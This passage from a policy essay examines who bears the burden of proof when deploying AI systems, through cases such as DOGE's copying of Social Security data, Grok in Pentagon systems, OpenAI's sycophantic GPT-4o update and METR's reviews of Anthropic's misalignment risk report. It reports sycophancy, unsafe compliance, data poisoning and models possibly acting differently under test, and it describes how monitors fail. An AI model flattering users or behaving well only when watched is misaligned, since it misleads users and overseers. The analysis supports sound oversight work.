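Now suppose the Army wants to connect its copy to soldiers' medical records. An Army official who thought this unsafe could no longer refuse to sign an ATO and would instead have to get the system onto the no list. But that list is meant for types of platform or mission, and the danger here comes from one connection. Carroll recognises that a new setting can make an earlier assessment "completely outdated", and relies on the AI red team to notice. Unless the red team had tested the Army's set-up in advance, the assistant would already have access to the records when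 the team started looking.

The startup then adapts its product to summarise warnings for a nuclear command system, which commanders would use to detect an attack and direct nuclear forces. Carroll would put that system on the no list, along with nuclear submarines and next-generation fighter aircraft, so an earlier ATO for the assistant would not be enough. She also proposes AI agents that collect and share security assessments across the government, but she would permanently exclude the nuclear command system from this sharing. A collection of the government's known weaknesses would be very valuable to a foreign spy.

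The Defense Innovation Board's advisers listed no exclusions to their recommendation about IT, cloud and network security. They may have assumed that nobody would apply it to nuclear weapons. If someone did, holding the startup liable after a false warning of an attack would do very little good.

### When a later check is enough

The deployment threshold shows why the two systems need different treatment. In the launch example, a faulty system did 100 units of harm and delay did 5, so the threshold was 4.8%. A check after deployment can limit the harm from a fault, though it doesn't make the fault less likely. If monitoring always caught the fault after a tenth of the harm had occurred, H would fall from 100 to 10 and the threshold would rise to 5/15, or about 33%. The institution could then deploy a system with a 10% chance of a fault, which it should have held back without monitoring.

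That result depends heavily on the quality of the monitoring. If monitoring caught only half of all faults that early and missed the rest, the average harm would be 55 and the threshold about 8.3%, so the institution should hold the system after all. In a nuclear command system, most of the harm could come at once, which leaves H near 100 however good the monitoring is.

A later check can therefore replace an earlier one only under four conditions.

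| Condition | Document assistant | Nuclear command system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm quickly | Likely for a break-in, less likely for bad summaries | A fault may appear only in a crisis |
| Someone can withdraw the system | Yes, staff can read the reports themselves | Only if a backup is ready |
| The damage can be undone | Yes for most bad summaries, no for leaked records | No |
| Someone has the power and staff to withdraw it | Depends on the office | The power may exist, but perhaps not the time |

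Security monitoring detects only some kinds of harm. An assistant could omit the most important sentence from its summaries for months without triggering an alert on a dashboard built to detect intruders. The DoD guide to AI security leaves performance standards to other guidance, so a team could follow it carefully and still miss these omissions.

Software is easiest to withdraw when its maker runs it centrally. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its GPT-4o model within days. It is harder to withdraw a drone that is out of radio contact, or an assistant that has replaced the people who used to read reports.

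Even the document assistant fails the third condition if it handles sensitive records, because nobody can take back a copied file. But an institution can do some checks before deployment and others after. It could let the assistant summarise public documents and monitor its work for mistakes, but require proof of security before connecting it to personnel files.

The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook because it depends on the institution, not the technology. Burwell told agencies in 2013 to have enough trained staff for monitoring. Carroll reports that FedRAMP still describes hiring and keeping staff as its greatest risk. An official who finds a fault must then interrupt a service people are using, which can be harder than withholding approval, as at Davis-Besse.

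An institution can reduce that difficulty by deciding in advance what will make it withdraw a system. The Pentagon's criteria for continuous authorization already require alerts when a system goes outside approved limits. But an alert may lead only to a review, after which the security chief decides whether to revoke the authorization. If the alert instead suspended the system until its team explained the problem, the burden of proof would stay with the team. Carroll similarly suggests that officials set rules to automatically remove systems whose teams fail to fix known vulnerabilities.

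## Who answers for a risk once it has been accepted?

Some risk remains after an agency does its checks, and an authorizing official has to sign a risk acceptance for it. The official has the authority to decide that the agency will run the risk, but other people bear most of the exposure to harm. For example, an official who accepts the risk of a data leak might lose their job if one happens, while the people in the database could lose their savings.

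Officials made two such decisions in 2025 and 2026 despite warnings from the government's own specialists. One put a copy of the country's Social Security records in a cloud environment that security staff had rated high-risk. The other opened the Pentagon's classified systems to Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI.

### Copying the Social Security database

In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Musk built up the group, which placed software engineers in many agencies. In March, after unions sued, a judge barred DOGE's team at the Social Security Administration from accessing personal data. The Supreme Court suspended the ban on June 6, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing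 that the government hadn't shown that waiting would do irreparable harm.

Four days later, a DOGE engineer asked for a new place to put a copy of Numident. This database holds what people submit when they apply for a Social Security card, including their names, birth dates, addresses and parents' Social Security numbers. It covers more than 300 million Americans.

Most of what the public knows about the request comes from Charles Borges, then the SSA's chief data officer. On August 26, his lawyers sent *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (Government Accountability Project, 2025) to Congress and to the office that handles federal whistleblowers. They attached internal emails and memos, which Nehamas reviewed for the New York Times article *DOGE Put Critical Social Security Data at Risk, Whistle-Blower Says* (2025). Other parts of the disclosure rest on what colleagues told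 Borges.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 10 | John Solly, a DOGE engineer, asked for a cloud environment that could hold Numident | Documents |
| June 11 | The request grew to include full administrative control of the environment | Documents |
| June 12 | A career official sent a risk acceptance form to Aram Moghaddassi, the chief information officer | Documents |
| June 16 | Joe Cunningham, the acting security chief, told Moghaddassi that the request was high-risk and needed his sign-off | Documents |
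| June 23–24 | Staff granted administrative control but held back the data until they could discuss how to monitor it | Documents |
| After June 24 | The information security office decided that live data must not go into a test environment | Reports to Borges |
| June 25 | Cunningham asked Michael Russo, a senior DOGE-aligned official, to authorize the copy. Russo replied "Approved" within half an hour | Documents |
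| Late June | Nobody outside the DOGE group could see what code it was running on the data | Reports to Borges; the SSA says its security team had oversight |
| July 15 | Moghaddassi signed a provisional authorization to operate (ATO) | Documents, though the lawyers say only that it "apparently" covers this project |

Moghaddassi wrote in the authorization: "I have determined the business need is higher than the security risk". He added, "I accept all risks".

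The risk acceptance form gave the request a score of 15. It called the risk both "high" and "very high", and Borges's lawyers point out that a score of 15 falls in the "very high" band. The form listed four problems with giving the engineers control:

- The project had no ATO.
- The engineers could import Numident and any other live SSA data, and a breach of Numident would have a "catastrophic impact".
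- They could create services that anyone on the internet could reach.
- They could switch on cloud services that the government had not approved.

It recommended that the engineers avoid using live data, work with the division that normally runs the SSA's cloud, and get an authorization to operate (ATO). Borges didn't think the project was dangerous if it had proper security controls.

The approvals also seem to have come in the wrong order. Cunningham had written that policy required the chief information officer to accept the risk. Russo had held that job until March but was an adviser by June, and the disclosure contains no earlier written acceptance by Moghaddassi. After Russo's approval, an employee wrote that a colleague would transfer the data "shortly". Numident may therefore have been in the new environment for almost three weeks before the official with authority over the risk accepted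 it in writing.

Moghaddassi also had a stake in the answer. He had joined the SSA as a DOGE engineer in March and became chief information officer in June. In August an employee told Borges that Moghaddassi owned the two cloud accounts involved, that they contained both test and live environments, and that the usual division didn't manage them. If the employee was right, Moghaddassi filled two roles in NIST's framework, the system owner who gathers the evidence and the authorizing official who judges it.

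### What the agency answered

A spokesman, Nick Perrine, told the New York Times that the data was in "a longstanding environment" that the SSA had walled off from the internet. He said senior career officials had administrative access, with oversight by the security team, and that the agency was "not aware of any compromise". Borges had not alleged a breach either; he had complained that the data was at risk and that he couldn't find out how well the agency was protecting it.

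Perrine's statement is hard to reconcile with what the employee said two weeks earlier, that the accounts were self-administered. Career officials may have had access alongside the DOGE engineers, or the SSA may have changed the arrangement after Borges started asking questions. The statement also doesn't resolve one of the main concerns raised in the form, because anyone with full administrative control may be able to open a closed environment to the internet later.

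A report that no compromise has occurred is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one, just as reviewers' silence means little if they are afraid to object. Borges alleged that the project lacked independent monitoring, so such a report could not settle his complaint.

In September, Senator Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the finance committee, asked whether anyone had accessed or leaked Numident data without authorization (Crapo (2025), in *Crapo Requests Information on Social Security Data Protections*). The SSA's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, replied within a week that a thorough review had found no unauthorized access, leak, hack or sharing (Bisignano (2025), in *Letter from Commissioner Bisignano to Chairman Crapo*). His reply and everything in Borges's disclosure could both be true. Russo had approved the copy and Moghaddassi had authorized the system, so the engineers'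 access was authorized on paper, but Borges was objecting to the authorization itself.

### What courts and auditors found in 2026

On January 16, 2026, the Justice Department corrected several statements it had made in the unions' lawsuit. A lawyer for the unions attached the full correction to a letter to the appeals court (Swift (2026), in *AFSCME v. SSA*). It included three admissions about March 2025:

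- From March 7 to 17, DOGE team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers the SSA had not approved for this. The SSA couldn't establish what they had shared or whether it was still there.
- On March 3 a team member emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in two DOGE staff outside the SSA. The SSA believed the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people but couldn't open it to check.
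- On the morning of March 24, four days after the judge's ban, a team member searched personal data in Numident.

Sadoudi (2026), in *DOJ Court Filing Validates Social Security Whistleblower's Claims*, calls the correction a partial validation of what Borges had reported, and American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* says it "seemingly confirmed" his allegations. The correction supports his general complaint that the DOGE team got around safeguards, but it contains nothing about the cloud copy made in June.

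The correction weakens the agency's assurances. The SSA had told the court in March 2025 that it monitored its network continuously, yet it learned about Cloudflare only from a review of records it obtained in October or later. That was after Bisignano's "thorough review". The SSA repeated his denial to two Democratic senators on January 6, according to *Letter from Sens. Whitehouse and Wyden to SSA re DOGE* (2026). It had already told government lawyers on December 10 that the team might have broken agency policy and the judge's order. The March 24 search is hard to reconcile with a denial of all unauthorized access, unless the agency counted access as authorized until someone switched it off.

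In April the appeals court ruled that the unions could sue, because disclosing people's records to DOGE was a harm in itself, even if nobody misused them. But it threw out the earlier ban on access because the unions hadn't shown irreparable harm. People might still win damages or a permanent order later. Damages could compensate someone for a leaked Social Security number but couldn't make the number secret again.

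The trial judge then ordered the government to hand over evidence. The government argued in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that the judge refused to withdraw the order.

No court has ruled on the cloud copy, and no inspector general appears to have published a finding on it. The SSA has also given Congress little information. FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026) reports that the two senators were still asking in July for the results of a security review that Bisignano promised at his confirmation hearing in March 2025.

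Findings about other agencies suggest that such decisions are hard to reconstruct afterwards. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) examined six agencies, not including the SSA. At four of them, DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but GAO couldn't determine how much access because the agencies didn't provide enough information. The other two didn't answer GAO's questions about access.

In October a judge ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had broken the law by giving DOGE millions of employee records. The government had no credible explanation of why DOGE needed personal information to modernise the agency, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The court left the remedy for later (Trujillo, 2026, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*). Long after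 the disclosure, the court was asking for an explanation that officials could have written down before they shared the records.

### Grok in classified systems

On February 23, 2026, a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to let the military use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had been the only AI model on those systems. The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, but xAI had agreed to all lawful uses of Grok.

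Four days later, the press reported that several parts of the government had warned about Grok. The warnings are not public, and most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal for *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

The Pentagon's National Security Agency reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with others, including Claude. The review is classified, but it reportedly deterred some Pentagon offices from using Grok. The Pentagon's AI office also declined to pursue Grok under the Biden administration, partly because it thought xAI had not tried hard enough to attack its own model and fix the weaknesses.

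The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of the buying for civilian agencies. A report by its AI team described Grok's failures as part of "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning it tended to go along with harmful requests when nothing outside the model stopped it. Largely because of safety concerns, the GSA kept Grok off a site where federal staff try out AI models, though officials were told to add xAI's logo to the page.

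Matthew Johnson ran the Pentagon's understaffed Responsible AI Division. His team sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it met government ethics standards. He resigned in mid-February, partly because he felt that safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. Johnson didn't confirm this, but pointed reporters to a farewell post praising his team for delivering in "impossible situations".

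The Wall Street Journal also printed the official replies. Josh Gruenbaum of the GSA said the agency evaluated models rigorously and, in this instance, "followed established procedures". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department was excited to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok "in the very near future". Neither official addressed any specific warning in his statement. Musk and xAI didn't respond to requests for comment.

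In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for a copy of the agreement. She also asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to address the concerns of the NSA, the GSA and Johnson, and whether it had tested Grok as it would any other purchase. If Hegseth answered, his reply doesn't seem to be public. Without the agreement or a risk acceptance, outsiders can't tell who accepted the risk, or whether the classified systems still needed a separate security approval.

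The August release on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, doesn't fill that gap. Vincent reports that Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The deployment was large, on a portal built for more than three million people, but it wasn't classified. An official explained the release by saying the department was "moving at wartime speed".

Impact levels also apply to the cloud environment that hosts a model. One reported worry about Grok was data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data behind a model so that the model gives wrong answers. A model with that weakness could mislead its users even in a very secure environment. The Pentagon may have tested for this separately, but it hasn't published any results.

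### Who objected, and who would be harmed

| | Social Security database | Grok in classified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected? | Security staff before the copy, Borges after it | Reviewers at the NSA and GSA, and Johnson's team, according to press reports |
| What were their reasons? | Four written problems and three recommended conditions | Weak safeguards and security flaws; the full documents aren't public |
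| What reasons did officials give for going ahead? | An unspecified "business need" | None that addressed a particular warning |
| Who could hear an appeal? | Inside, the chief information officer; outside, Congress, the whistleblower office and the courts | Inside, the chain of command; outside, Congress |
| Who would bear the harm? | Anyone with a Social Security number | Troops, intelligence sources and people near a mistaken strike |

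The SSA's record is better than the record on Grok in one respect. Moghaddassi signed his name, so the public knows who accepted the risk and can compare the sentence he wrote with the form he had received. For Grok, the public has only statements from spokesmen.

Appeals worked badly in both cases. Inside the SSA, the objection went to the official who owned the accounts. Nobody had told Borges about the project earlier, so he didn't take his concerns to his superiors until August 6, about six weeks after Russo approved the copy. He then wrote to several offices. Some staff answered, but the DOGE engineers didn't, and he learned that the agency's lawyers had advised employees not to respond to him. Going to Congress got him a hearing but couldn't undo the copy. Johnson's team could send memos to its superiors, but the Pentagon seems to have been free to ignore the NSA's findings and the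 GSA's report.

The people who would be harmed had even less say. Nobody consulted the people whose records are in Numident, and most of them could have learned about the copy only from the news. A soldier whose plans leak through an AI model may never find out that the model was the cause.

### What a signature settles

A risk acceptance records that someone with the authority to run a risk has agreed to run it. Borges and the security staff were asking other questions, such as who would notice if an engineer exposed the database. Moghaddassi could complete the procedure without answering them because it required only his signature. The four problems on the form were the same on July 16 as on July 14, but the project now had a provisional ATO.

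"I accept all risks" also sounds as if Moghaddassi would bear them. Borges's lawyers objected that "it is the American people who assume the risk". Moghaddassi presumably has a record in Numident, so he was exposed too, but only as one of more than 300 million people. If a leak cost each of them $50 in wasted time and bank charges, the total would be $15 billion. A 1% chance of a leak would then be equivalent to a loss of $150 million, which no official could repay.

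Officials also leave their posts while the risks they accepted remain. DOGE's temporary organisation expired in July 2026, and the SSA was arguing in April that its own DOGE team no longer existed. A stolen Social Security number can be useful to a thief for as long as its owner lives. Some people may not expect to be held accountable even while they are in office. American Oversight describes a second whistleblower complaint, under investigation in March 2026, about a former DOGE engineer at the SSA. He allegedly told colleagues that he had put Numident on a thumb drive to use in a new job and expected a presidential pardon if this turned out to be illegal. These allegations are unproven.

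Moghaddassi's reason was that the business need outweighed the security risk. That is the right form of reason, because the deployment threshold is based on the same comparison, but he gave no estimate of either the need or the risk. According to Borges, the purpose was to improve how the SSA exchanged data with other agencies, which may well be valuable.

The bigger weakness is that the sentence compares the project only with doing nothing, although the form included a safer version that used sanitized data, from which staff have removed personal details. Suppose the project would be worth 10 units with live data and 8 with sanitized data, and a leak of the live data would do 1,000 units of harm. Using live data is better than cancelling the project if the chance of a leak is below 1%. But live data adds only 2 units over sanitized data, so it is the better choice of the two only if the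 chance of a leak is below 0.2%. An official who skips the second comparison could accept up to five times as much risk as using live data justifies.

Answering the form would have meant explaining why sanitized data wouldn't be enough, who outside the DOGE group would check the access logs, and what would stop an engineer from opening the environment to the internet. If Moghaddassi had good answers, writing them down would probably have taken an afternoon.

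### The freedom to overrule advisers

There is a serious case for letting officials overrule objections. A security specialist knows how a database might leak but may know little about what the agency could do with it. If every specialist had a veto, the most cautious one would make the decision, and the official would be blamed for delays without being able to end them. It makes little sense to hold someone accountable for a choice they weren't free to make. NIST's rule that an authorizing official can't delegate the acceptance of risk also keeps authority and accountability together, so one identifiable person is responsible for the decision. Voters can also punish a president whose appointees choose badly, but they have no similar power over career security staff.

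There were also reasons for both decisions. The NSA's review of Grok was 15 months old when xAI signed the agreement, and AI models change a great deal in that time. Relying on a single model in classified systems was also a risk, particularly during a dispute with its maker. Officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. At the SSA, Cunningham didn't refuse the request but told Moghaddassi that policy required his sign-off, so the security staff themselves treated the decision as his to make.

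The officials may also have been right. Nobody has shown that anyone stole data from the cloud copy or that Grok leaked a secret. This doesn't prove the warnings were mistaken, any more than the successful shuttle launches did, but an official shouldn't have to wait until every adviser is satisfied.

This argument supports officials' freedom to decide against their advisers, but not to do so without answering them. It also depends on officials being accountable, which requires three things that were missing or doubtful at the SSA. First, someone has to be able to detect the harm. If Borges is right that the environment had no independent monitoring, the risk Moghaddassi accepted included not finding out if something went wrong. Second, there has to be a record that an outsider can examine. Third, the person who signs shouldn't also be the one who wants the system, because an official can't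 impartially overrule advisers on a request from their own team.

The rules on giving reasons are also lopsided. A Pentagon official who turns down a request for a counter-drone weapon must now send written reasons to a task force, and Congress has called for written justification for ATO delays. Russo, however, approved the copy of Numident with one word. If reviewers should explain a refusal because delay can hurt people they never meet, officials should also explain why they accept a risk, since that can hurt such people too.

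A duty to explain could become another empty formality, with officials pasting the same paragraph about business needs into every file. One way to discourage this is to let the objector reply, and to send the explanation and the reply to someone with no stake in the project, such as an inspector general, before the system goes live. The official could still go ahead despite the reply. In an emergency, the review could follow the decision by a few days. The SSA wasn't in that position, since 20 days passed between Russo's approval and Moghaddassi's signature.

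## Who must prove what when an AI company releases a model

When an AI company releases a model, its managers decide how much doubt is acceptable, and outsiders rarely learn what reviewers told those managers. In 2025, OpenAI published an unusually frank account of one such decision that had gone wrong.

### The update that felt "slightly off"

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI realised this by Sunday, two days later, changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

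OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it had run before the launch:

| Check | What it looked at | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
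| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and how much people used it | Users seemed to like it |

The testers had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it because users in the trial had liked it, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call".

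By that point the testers had the burden of proof. Managers had figures in favour of launching, and the testers' feeling that something was off wasn't enough to outweigh them. Roger Boisjoly was in the same position before the Challenger launch, when he couldn't quantify his concern about the cold. On the day OpenAI published its account, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial overrule the experts (Willison, 2025).

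The figures were also weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures what people like can't easily distinguish a flattering model from a good one, and a good result can even be a reason to worry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had initially put the chance that the update was seriously sycophantic at 10%, and expected users to like 90% of sycophantic updates but only 60% of sound ones. A successful trial should then have raised the chance of sycophancy to about 14%. If testers would feel uneasy about half of sycophantic updates and a tenth of sound ones, their unease should have raised it again, to about 45%.

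Users' ratings may also have helped cause the fault. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of rating used in training.

The managers had some reason to release the update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about several that turned out fine, their unease would have been weak evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published how often that happened. The company also noticed the problem quickly and could withdraw the update, which limited the harm. But withdrawing it couldn't undo anything users had already done on the model's bad advice, and OpenAI admits it had not fully recognised how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal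 advice. Because OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", users would probably have lost little by waiting another week for more testing.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the user trial looks good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also said it would add a sycophancy test and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. Testers no longer need a measurement to stop a launch, but a manager still has to judge whether their concern is strong enough.

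### Disputes at Google, OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI described its own mistake. In other disputes the public has had to rely on leaks and on the company's reply.

Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Jen Gennai, who led a responsible-innovation team at Google, overruled her reviewers shortly before the company launched its chatbot Bard. They had written that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers.

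If the launch really was limited, her answer was reasonable, because a fault does less harm when there are fewer users. Google opened Bard in March to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain. In May it dropped the list and expanded to more than 180 countries. A decision to allow an experiment doesn't justify a release on that scale, so Google should have reconsidered the reviewers' objection.

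The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a forthcoming model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

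Both accounts could be true. Automation speeds up tests for known dangers, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought of yet. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was an intermediate case, because OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time but nobody had built a release test for it. A shorter review doesn't formally change who has the burden of proof, but it leaves more questions open on launch day, so the company relies on its default for more of them.

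NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones.

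Using a questionnaire to decide which products get human review is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers if it can identify the risky ones. But the team that wants to launch a product also describes it. The team can't report a danger it hasn't noticed, and if it describes the product as routine, a human reviewer may never see it. Under the older system, a product waited until reviewers acted, but now someone who wants it to wait has to find a reason to pull it out of the queue.

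### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework for their most advanced models. The frameworks identify dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs if it has one. The frameworks matter most when tests can't show whether a model has such an ability.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was safely below the dangerous level of capability, or else act as though the model had reached it. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

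Anthropic has since changed the policy. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic now also publishes periodic reports that make a case for how high the overall risk is. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes revised thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that help develop new biological and chemical weapons.

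OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability. In July 2025, OpenAI applied this rule to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, treating it as "High" in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. But the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so the safeguards OpenAI must have in place can depend partly on what other companies have done.

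Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind sets warning levels below the dangerous levels to leave a margin for error. If a model reaches a dangerous level, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before general release.

| Company | If tests can't settle whether a model has a dangerous ability | Who judges whether the safeguards are enough? |
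|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2025, assume that it does and add safeguards; since 2026, also argue for the overall level of risk in a report | Its own leaders |
| OpenAI | Has assumed that it does, as a precaution, and added safeguards | Its own leaders, with an internal advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | A warning level prompts a response before the model reaches the dangerous one | An internal governance body |

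In practice, an inconclusive test has usually led to a release with more safeguards. This can be a good compromise because safeguards that limit the harm, like monitoring, raise the deployment threshold. If they prevented four-fifths of the harm in the launch example, the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 20%, so the company could release a model with a 10% chance of a serious fault.

But that depends on the safeguards working, and the evidence about them may be inconclusive too. The frameworks are much less definite here, requiring safeguards to be adequate or sufficient without giving a figure like the nuclear industry's one in 10,000 years. The company produces the evidence, as an applicant for an authorization to operate (ATO) does, but it also decides whether the evidence is good enough. A manager with a launch tomorrow could follow the framework exactly and still decide every close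 call in favor of release.

### Low risk that nobody has ruled out

Outside reviewers can check a company's judgment, but so far they have mostly done so after the model was in use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined several of Anthropic's arguments in 2026.

Part of Anthropic's August report concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, widespread misalignment that it had missed. If something did go wrong, it thought monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. Anthropic also listed ways it could be mistaken. For example, its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

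In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

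These conclusions are compatible. Suppose a reviewer's best guess is a 2% chance of a serious fault, but the evidence can't exclude 15%. If the company goes by the best guess, it should run the model, because 2% is below the 4.8% threshold. If it has to rule out danger, it should hold the model back, because 15% is well above the threshold. An executive who says METR agreed the risk was low and a critic who says METR found the case for safety inadequate could both be telling the truth, because they would be applying different burdens of proof to the same review.

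METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. A model that can't do much damage is fairly safe even if nobody understands its goals, but each new model can do more. If limited ability is the main evidence of safety, Anthropic will have to make its case again with every large improvement, and will need better evidence about alignment and safeguards as that evidence weakens.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out parts of it, but removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the public report would probably have reassured readers too much.

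METR had disagreed with Anthropic more directly in May, when it found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claim of a "very low" risk from models automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. This suggests that an outside reviewer with no power to stop a release can still change what a company claims.

METR returned to the subject with much better access in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Under the 2025 rule, the threshold would have counted as crossed if Anthropic couldn't rule it out.

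Even with more access, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is a fair reason if the details are as useful as Anthropic thinks, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, much as METR once had to trust Anthropic's.

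People were using the July models while METR did this work. If METR had concluded in November that the risk was unacceptable, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the models after months of use, which is harder than delaying a launch.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic has also been the party seeking restrictions in such a dispute, when the January memo's "any lawful use" clause conflicted with its limits on military use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened, and most of the facts are undisputed.

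The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026 its terms let the Pentagon use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, among other things.

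Anthropic gave different reasons for objecting to lethal autonomous warfare and to mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. This is an ordinary reviewer's objection about a system's performance, and tests could in principle answer it. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was partly about performance too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address, a concern that no test of the model could settle.

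The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide, because they answer for military operations and a software company doesn't. Michael also worried about delays. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Nobody would want a unit under attack to wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position in the case, he objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

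Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's limits on the military's use of Claude were also only contract terms. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do on military systems, and can't change or shut down a model once it is there. An officer who ignored the limits in an emergency would have broken the contract, but Anthropic couldn't have stopped Claude from working. The Pentagon could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to make that switch easier.

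Without the limits, anyone who wanted to use Claude in an autonomous weapon would have to convince only the Pentagon's own reviewers, who are in short supply, that it was reliable enough.

### From a contract dispute to a security risk

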